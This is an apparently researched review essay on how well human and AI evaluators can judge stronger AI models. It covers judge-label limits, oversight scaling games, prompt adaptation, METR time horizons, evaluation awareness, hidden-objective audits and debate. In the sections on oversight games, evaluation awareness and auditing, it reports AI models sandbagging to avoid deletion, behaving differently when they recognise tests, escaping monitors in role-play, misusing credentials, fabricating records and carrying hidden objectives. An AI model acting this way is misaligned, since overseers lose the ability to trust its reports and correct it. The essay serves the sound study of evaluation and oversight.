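Suppose a team wants to estimate how often a new model succeeds, using some expensive expert labels and unlimited verdicts from an AI judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the theorem, mentioned in the previous section, that limits how many labels such a judge can save. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model succeeds, adding its verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. With 100 labels and a million verdicts, the team can't estimate the success rate more precisely than it could with 200 labels and no judge.

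The reason is roughly that the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does. If a model fails on two tasks in ten and the judge is wrong about two in ten, the judge's errors are as numerous as the failures it is supposed to count. The exact limit depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results:

value of each label ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Dorner and colleagues show that r² can't exceed 0.5 for a judge like this, which gives the factor of two.

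In this invented example, the model succeeds 80% of the time, and the team wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4 percentage points. The team has unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Agreement with true labels | Value of each label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 1 | 384 |
| As error-prone as the model | 85% | 60% | 80% | 1.22 | 316 |
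| As error-prone, but never accepts a failure | 75% | 100% | 80% | 1.60 | 240 |
| Much better than the model | 96% | 91% | 95% | 3.57 | 108 |

A judge with 80% agreement does best here if it never accepts a failure, but even then it falls short of a factor of two. Getting close to that factor is possible only as the model's success rate approaches 100%.

The theorem assumes that every result is either a success or a failure, that the team picks the tasks to label at random, and that its estimate is right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, and that the team uses no information about the tasks except the labels and the judge's verdicts. The same limit applies to judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no, at least when the team uses prediction-powered inference.

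In practice, the difficulty of judging matters most. The judge's agreement rate and the model's success rate give a fair comparison of ability only if judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Someone who checks factorisations by multiplying will be right nearly every time, even if she is poor at factorising, so the limit doesn't apply to her. The limit also loosens gradually as the judge makes fewer mistakes relative to the model. If the judge makes half as many, each label can be worth at most four.

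Real judges mostly fell short of the limit. On MMLU's exam questions, the value of a label stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Labels became more valuable when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, but their value still stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

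The paper also shows that a high agreement rate guarantees little. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts will match the true labels on 82% of answers. The judge will also report the right success rate, even though its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

A weak judge can even rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by how often their answers match its own. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, so it gives the first model 95% when its true score is 85%, and the second 85% when its true score is 95%.

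Dorner and colleagues point out that the proof applies equally to human judges, such as crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model. Practice matters only if it changes the graders' accuracy. If practice moved graders from the second row of the table to the last, the team would need 108 labels instead of 316. But if their accuracy stayed below the model's success rate, the limit would still hold, however many years they had worked.

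### A pass sets a floor

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on the observation that a judge can't penalise a difference it can't see, even with unlimited expert time. Every evaluator sorts what it sees into groups whose members look alike to it, and its verdicts can't depend on differences within a group.

Suppose a judge reads only the last line of a worked solution. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge can't tell a valid solution from a flawed one that ends in the same digit, so to this judge the 20 solutions form ten pairs. The judge shows an examinee a solution and asks for one that matches it.

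A careful examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, while a hasty one reads only the answer and always replies with a valid solution. When shown a flawed solution ending in 7, the careful examinee returns a flawed solution ending in 7, and the hasty one returns a valid solution with the same answer. The judge sees a 7 both times. Both examinees pass all 20 rounds, and the judge cannot tell that one notices more than the other.

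Passing still shows that an examinee can make every distinction the judge makes. An examinee who misread every 8 as a 3 would have to give the same reply to both digits, and would fail on one of them. A pass therefore establishes a minimum level of ability, but it doesn't limit how much more able the examinee might be, because the examinee might make many distinctions that the judge doesn't.

More or harder questions wouldn't help this judge as long as it reads only the last line. Adding a second judge that reads only the reasoning would help a great deal, because the hasty examinee would then fail on all ten flawed solutions. By the same logic, a panel whose members all notice the same things can detect no more than any one of them. Mahran also shows that evaluators can't discover their own blind spots unaided, because if two cases look identical to a judge that sees them one at a time,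 it can't distinguish them from one case seen twice.

The theory idealises a good deal:

- Evaluators either see a difference or they don't, whereas real people notice things on some days and miss them on others.
- The examinee gives the same reply whenever it sees the same thing, and remembers nothing between questions.
- The judge tries every case, which is impossible outside a toy example.
- Seeing a difference is necessary for doing a task well but not sufficient. A system that merely copied its input would pass the matching test without understanding any of it.

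Relaxing the rule about replies weakens the floor but doesn't remove it. An examinee who can't tell 3 from 8 and answers at random has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both digits. If the judge asks about each digit five times, the chance of passing every time falls to at most 1 in 1,024. The case where an examinee only partly notices a difference is still unsolved.

In this theory, experience makes a grader a better evaluator when it teaches her to see something new, such as how to read the reasoning in a solution. Grading another thousand solutions by their last lines would not improve her judgment.

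### Harder problems and better solvers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly checking gets worse in practice, which can't be derived from theorems. Fifteen models solved problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and checked one another's solutions without an answer key. A "positive" here is a correct solution.

Harder problems mainly made checkers reject more correct solutions, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so when their own answer was wrong, they marked the solver's as wrong instead. Mistakes of this kind appeared in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on the hard problem set.

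When the solver was stronger, checkers accepted slightly more of its correct solutions but missed far more of its errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the difference doesn't arise simply because the solvers failed on different problems. Blind spots shared by the two Qwen models might explain some of the gap, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

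Weak solvers contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong solvers tended to make an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Li's coding judges, which accepted more of the stronger agents' failed patches, may have faced a similar problem.

A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking improved steadily with the checker's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics, the average of the two success rates (accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones) levelled off at around 65%, a Youden index of about 0.30. On hard problems in the other two fields, more capable checkers were hardly better. GPT-4o was barely more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B for filtering strong solvers' work.

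None of these checkers had practised on a particular solver's mistakes, so the results show how much worse checkers do on strong output than on weak output, but not how much retraining would help. A checker that learned to look for overlooked cases might recover some of the lost performance.

### Success as a function of the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an overseer's chance of success from the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to misbehave and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a 400-point gap means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

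| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These figures assume that the overseer may work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The debate result looks the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

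In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge, so the judge's own ability mattered more than the gap between judge and debaters. In the coding game, by contrast, ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, though the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot.

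The percentages are unreliable as forecasts. The 10.0% for hidden flaws comes from extending fitted lines, on the assumption that neither side's skill ever levels off. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their models were only following instructions to deceive, and that many of the hidden flaws would be obvious to a person.

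The shape of the curve they propose will probably hold up better than the numbers. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at a game and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises with ability until the player has mastered the game, after which more ability doesn't help. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who goes first and always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, even to a superintelligence. An overseer who has mastered her game in this way doesn't need to be as capable as the system she oversees. An overseer below the lower threshold gains nothing from practice until she has learned enough to play at all.

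### People and models deciding together

A person who reads a model's suggestion and then decides is judging the model's work one case at a time. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone, and both together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

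On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from the same experiment, with equally accurate AI advice, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
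|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Both tasks left room for improvement, but only the people classifying birds, who knew the subject, achieved it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That fits the results, though the pooled studies don't test it directly. The type of participant, the AI's stated confidence and its explanations made no significant difference.

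Few of these people had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 told participants the right answer afterwards in any condition. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

When people got such feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 below. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. No study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies could explain these results. It is plausible that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether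 it was any good.

People can also improve a joint score without becoming better judges of the AI. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals. Someone who learned to accept every AI verdict on hotel reviews would raise the joint score from 69% to 73%, but would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

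### What more experience could repair

Practice is most likely to help with mistakes that an evaluator can understand once someone points them out. The faulty programs in Wen's experiment probably contained mistakes of this kind. A grader who knows enough mathematics to notice an overlooked case can learn to look for one in a strong solver's tidy proof. Experience with feedback can also correct misplaced trust and excessive strictness, since correcting them doesn't require her to know more about the subject.

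Experience with a model's work can't replace knowledge of the subject. If a grader still can't follow a proof after someone has explained the error, reading more proofs by the same model won't help much. She needs to study the subject, use a tool that checks the proof, or get a correct answer to compare it with. Other methods, such as debate, are meant to make the error simple enough for her to understand.

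A team can find out which problem it has by showing graders known errors with explanations and then testing them on new ones. If the graders clearly improve, they lacked experience. If they don't, the cause is less certain, because the training may have been too short or poorly designed. One of Singh's AI judges recovered almost none of the drop with one training method and all of it with another.

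Practice also requires a source of correct answers. For factorisations and chess games, one will always be available. For research plans, the feedback may come years later, when the model that wrote them is long out of use. And if no expert can find a certain kind of error in the newest model's work, nobody can assemble the examples a grader would need to learn to spot it.

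## Does skill at testing older models carry over to newer ones?

A grader only judges answers, but a tester also has to get them from the model, by choosing the task, writing the prompt, supplying tools and deciding when to stop. If she does this badly, the model fails at something it could have done, and her report understates its ability. A failure therefore shows only that the model didn't do the task with that set-up, whereas a pass shows that it can do at least that much.

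Much of the skill in elicitation is knowing how to work around a model's weaknesses. Suppose last year's model lost track of long programming jobs. A tester learned to break each job into ten small steps and to stop after an hour, because the model never achieved anything in the second hour. This year's model might do better with its own plan and eight hours to carry it out. If so, her steps hold it to a worse plan, and her time limit cuts it off too early. She will probably still see some improvement over last year's model, but she won't be able to tell from her results how much better the new one could have done.

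She has a good reason to keep the old set-up, though. If she changes the prompts and the model together, she can't tell which raised the score. To separate their effects, she has to run both sets of prompts on both models.

### Old prompts on a new model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and up to 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts for an OpenAI image generator. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the stronger DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which one they had. A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting their prompts. The best fifth of participants earned a bonus that tripled their pay.

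The experimenters later ran the first two groups' prompts on both generators. They made ten pictures from each prompt and used image-comparison software to score how closely the pictures resembled the target. The table shows the average change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 running the prompts people wrote for it.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
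| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The better model accounts for 51% of the total gain and the changed prompts for the rest. A company that tested DALL-E 3 only with its old DALL-E 2 prompts would have seen about half of the improvement. DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, but these made no significant difference on DALL-E 2, which couldn't follow the extra detail.

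The total gain was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. The prompts' share is the less certain part because it comes from comparing two different groups of people (p = 0.024). I also wouldn't assume that the exact split holds for other kinds of model.

 

None of these participants were expert prompt writers, but they quickly worked out by trial and error what their generator could do. The benefit of adapting didn't differ significantly between the strongest and weakest performers. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, it often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning, and DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58%.

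A tester has a harder job than the participants, who could see the target beside each attempt and knew at once how far off they were. Someone testing whether a model can design an experiment doesn't know what the model's best design would look like. When her results stop improving, she may have reached the model's limit or only the limit of her own skill. The experiment also used different people for each generator, so it doesn't show how long someone with years of DALL-E 2 habits would take to drop them.

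Testers long told language models to think step by step before answering. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School found in 2025 that this still helped non-reasoning models a little on average, but gave reasoning models little or no benefit and made them take 20% to 80% longer. An instruction that once raised scores could therefore lower them in a test with a strict time limit.

### When a test runs out

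Good prompts can't fix a test whose hardest tasks are too easy for the model. To measure a model's time horizon, for example, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task METR has tested.

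In an invented example, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 65% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 77%. On 14 such tasks, the models would complete about nine and eleven, a difference that luck could easily produce. On 31 tasks, they would complete about 20 and 24, which is stronger but still weak evidence of a difference, even though one model can work on jobs twice as long as the other.

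In January, METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was still very uncertain, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes to the model solving some of the hardest tasks. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less.

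Longer tasks are expensive because specialists have to attempt them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of inventing the tasks.

The human times are also less certain than a single average suggests. METR's original analysis used only successful attempts and estimated the times for tasks nobody had completed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with these problems in mind. Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by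 less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more certain than any one model's score. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and that bias could still change the trend.

By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, if the longest tasks in a collection are four times the best model's horizon, the horizon will reach them in about seven months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once that happens, the human score no longer marks the top of the scale, and testers who have always asked whether a model is as good as an expert need to ask something else.

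METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models design an AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it. They considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

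These tasks leave plenty of room for better performance, but METR gave up automatic checking to achieve that. Its researchers judge evaluation designs by their own standards, which could drift over a year of reading them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain difficult to establish.

Old tests can also make a model look too good. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which are easier to do and to check. So a tester who relies on familiar tasks might underrate a new model on long jobs and overrate it on messy ones.

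### Models that recognise a test

Testers who measure a model's behaviour, rather than its ability, assume that it will act the same way in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines this assumption. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards. It might also hide an ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a test in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Better prompting would not help a tester who mistook that score for the model's best effort.

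A large part of a behavioural tester's skill is building believable scenarios, and this skill dates quickly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A scenario that convinced older models may therefore look artificial to newer ones. Starting from real conversations helps, but models can still recognise a test from its simulated parts.

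Models that detect a test can behave worse in it, the opposite of what testers fear. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

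A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to explain part of the gap. When models guessed correctly, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, in which case ignoring the text would be the right response, they succeeded in 22.8%. The guesses weren't randomly assigned, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones, so the guesses may not have caused the difference. But a tester who assumed that models always behave better when they notice a test would have adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction.

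The test still had some value. OpenAI notes that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. This fits Irving and Askell's hope that comparisons would last better than absolute figures.

This awareness has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the company's automated audits, in which 43% of transcripts met this measure for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate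 of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

Older methods of detecting evaluation awareness can also fail on newer models. IAPS cites UK AISI's tests, in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

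### Auditors who look for a planted behaviour

When an audit finds no problems, the model may have none, or the auditors may have missed them, even if they have found problems before. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways its models misbehave, and the agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. These findings show that the agents can detect some problems, but not what share of problems they detect.

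Experimenters can measure that share by planting a behaviour themselves, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors that reward models make, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. It had in effect acquired a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

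Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the experimenters had done to it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used interpretability tools to look for meaningful patterns in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not uncover the objective.

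Three successes in four is a true positive rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. The experiment included only one model, which had been altered, so it couldn't measure the false positive rate, which is how often teams raise a false alarm on an unaltered model.

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether prior experience predicts success. The losing team had different access from the others, so its failure is weak evidence of its members' skill. If anything, the result suggests that access can matter more than differences in skill between competent teams. This is a practical concern for outside testers, who often have to use the same kind of interface as the losing team.

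A 2026 successor, *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent find more of the behaviours. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The agent did better with models trained on documents describing the behaviour than with models trained on examples of it.

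An auditor's record of finding one kind of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well they will find another, even when the underlying model stays the same. It may be weaker still for unplanted behaviour, because ordinary training doesn't always leave a document for auditors to find. Since *AuditBench* scores an AI agent, it can't show whether people who have audited many older models would do better on a new one than capable beginners with the same access.

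## When does experience carry over, and what helps it?

Radiologists have had to learn new imaging machines, and journal reviewers judge methods that nobody used when they trained. Both professions have had decades to find out how much experience still helps after such changes, and researchers have begun testing some of their remedies on AI systems.

### Prompt and clear feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They had seemed to disagree, because Klein studied fire commanders and others who made good decisions quickly, often without being able to explain them, while Kahneman studied experts who were confident and wrong. They concluded that an intuition is worth trusting if the environment is predictable and the expert has had a real chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice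 with quick, clear feedback. Poker is predictable enough to learn from because good play wins more often than bad play, even though a player can't know the next card.

Some AI evaluation tasks meet these conditions better than others. A programmer who reviews a model's code and then runs the tests finds out within minutes whether she was right. A red teamer knows at once when an attack on a model's safeguards works, but she may never hear about the attacks she didn't think of. Someone grading research plans may wait a year to find out whether the grades were right. A new model can also change the regularities, so that patterns evaluators learned from months of good feedback no longer hold.

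Journal reviewers do skilled evaluation for years with very little feedback. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, editors score every review from 1 to 5. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience?* (2010) describes an analysis of nearly 15,000 of these scores, covering about 1,500 reviewers over 14 years. Scores fell for 92% of reviewers and improved only slightly for the other 8%. The decline was slow, since the average reviewer would have taken 12.5 years to lose half a point, the smallest change known to matter to editors.

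Ageing, outdated knowledge or boredom could explain this. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor in chief and a co-author of the analysis, admitted in a comment that he still reviewed papers but no longer bothered to spell out all his concerns. An experienced reviewer who spots a fatal flaw and writes only three sentences about it would score badly, so some of the decline may come from reviewers writing down less of what they notice.

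Reviewers' backgrounds were no better guide. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the careers of 306 reviewers with editors' scores for 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and training in critical appraisal were not useful predictors of the scores. A statistical model that combined every characteristic would tell an acceptable review from an unacceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better in a simple comparison. The abstract counts this as a significant predictor, but the text doesn't list it among the predictors that remained significant after adjustment for the others.

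Training peer reviewers has mostly done little to improve their reviews. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers to a mentor from the journal's top 5% of reviewers or to the usual written materials. The 24 who completed the mentoring averaged 3.5 for review quality and the 22 others averaged 3.4, but the mentored reviewers had contacted their mentors only 2.6 times on average over three papers. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* pools ten randomised trials and finds little or no effect on review quality. In the one trial that counted errors found, trained reviewers caught an average of 3.25 out of 9 and untrained reviewers caught 2.7. Houry and colleagues also mention a self-taught course at another journal whose small benefit had disappeared after six months.

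One study with a narrower task had more success. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained on an online checklist were better than journals' usual process at spotting poorly reported clinical trials. A reviewer with a checklist needs less judgement because someone has already decided what she should look for. But the checklist won't help her find important errors that aren't on it. GPT-4o had a similar problem with Russell's guidebook when o1-pro wrote articles to evade it.

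I'm wary of concluding from these trials that feedback doesn't work. Reviewers mostly got advice, or an editor's mark out of five, long after they had finished with the paper. That is quite different from being told immediately that they missed an error in the third table. The Czech readers who saw the right answer after each pair of texts improved within a single session. Peer review is better evidence that years of practice add little without such answers.

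Research on peer review also suggests that good evaluators need continued monitoring. Callaham (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, found that good reviewers usually stay good for many years but a modest proportion get worse, and he recommended checking all reviewers' ratings about once a year. AI evaluators may need more frequent checks, because a year can span several generations of models.

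### Cues that survive the change

Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply a skill in a situation much like the one they learned it in, and far transfer when the situation is very different. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in 2002 that a century of research on far transfer had made little progress because researchers hadn't specified what "far" meant. They proposed rating distance separately by subject, place, time since learning, purpose, social setting and form of the task. They also distinguished between kinds of learned skill, since a general principle may be useful in more places than a fixed procedure.

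These scales describe the evaluator's situation, which can stay the same while the cues she relies on stop working. A grader who moves from one chatbot's answers to its successor's marks the same questions and changes almost nothing on any of the scales. A tester who moves from chatbots to agents that send emails and run programs changes at least the form of the task, and probably its purpose. The grader's experience ought therefore to carry over better, but Reader 3 in Russell's study made the shorter kind of move, from GPT-4o's articles to o1-pro's, and missed five out of six.

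US federal regulations require a doctor to have at least eight hours of training in a new type of mammography before she interprets its images independently. Clinics had to follow this rule when they moved from film to digital images, and again when they adopted tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. To qualify initially, a doctor needs at least 60 hours of education in mammography and must have read 240 examinations under supervision. Regulators therefore seem to expect most, but not all, of her skill to carry over to the new type.

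The doctor must attend eight hours of training but doesn't have to show that she reads the new images as accurately as the old ones, so the requirement is not evidence that eight hours is enough. The regulations do more to give her feedback. Clinics must follow up suspicious mammograms and compare the biopsy results with what the doctor reported, so over time she can learn which of her alarms were false.

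The comparison with AI is useful but probably too encouraging. A new imaging machine changes how a tumour looks but not the tumour itself, which hasn't adapted to the radiologist. A new model can make kinds of mistakes its predecessor never made, and training on human approval can favour mistakes that people miss. If radiologists need about eight hours to adjust to tomosynthesis, graders may need longer to adjust to a new model, and they will have to do so much more often.

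### Ranking players stronger than the judge

In chess, a program has successfully assessed players stronger than itself. In 2006, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a program called Crafty to compare world champions from different eras. For each position in the champions' title matches, they calculated the difference in value between the move the champion played and the move Crafty rated highest. A champion's score was the average of these differences. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, came out best.

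Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the champions. When its choice of move differed from a champion's, the champion may well have been right. The method could also favour players who kept their games simple, since simple positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko had tried to adjust for the complexity of the positions, but their adjustment also relied on Crafty.

In 2008 Guid, Pérez and Bratko answered the first objection by varying the program's strength, which they did by changing how many moves ahead it searched. They concluded that champions whose scores differed clearly would probably rank in the same order if a stronger program judged them.

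A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two plausible moves. A player finds the better one with probability p and the program finds it with probability q, independently. They choose the same move with probability

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the program is right only 70% of the time, it will agree with a player who is right 90% of the time on 66% of moves, and with one who is right 80% of the time on 62%. The program is worse than both players but still ranks them correctly. But the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4, so separating them with the same certainty takes more than eleven times as many positions as it would with a perfect judge.

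The program's mistakes need to be independent of the players' mistakes. If it tends to make the same mistakes as one player, it will score his bad moves as good ones and may rank him too high, as in Dorner's example of a judge that ranked the worse of two models first. This risk is greater for AI judges than it was for Crafty, because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Even a correct ranking comes from averaging over many moves. Crafty couldn't reliably identify whether a particular move by Capablanca was a mistake, and a weak grader who ranks two models correctly may be just as unable to judge whether a particular answer is safe to use.

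### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof-checking software such as Lean avoids the problem of outdated experience almost entirely. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on whether a student or a future AI model wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's article *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them. The withdrawals set a minimum of three faulty papers but don't give an error rate.

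Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, such as a theorem that itself contains the sign error. Someone who understands the subject must therefore check that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the paper. This is much less work than refereeing the whole proof, and it requires knowledge of mathematics, not experience with the model.

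Experts still had a role even for the most important results. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the proof didn't properly credit the human work it rests on, which proof checkers don't test for. But five leading specialists can't review hundreds of papers this way, and few other subjects have an automated checker like Lean.

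### A second model as critic

In subjects without a proof checker, a second model can look for flaws and show them to the evaluator. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using AI judges on programming and logic problems. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the proposer and critic then exchange rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family reads everything and decides whether the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

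They scored judges by macro-F1, which rewards a judge for identifying both right and wrong answers. A judge who approved every answer when 60.8% were right would be 60.8% accurate but would score only 37.8 out of 100 on macro-F1. The table includes three mathematics pairings from their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
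|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
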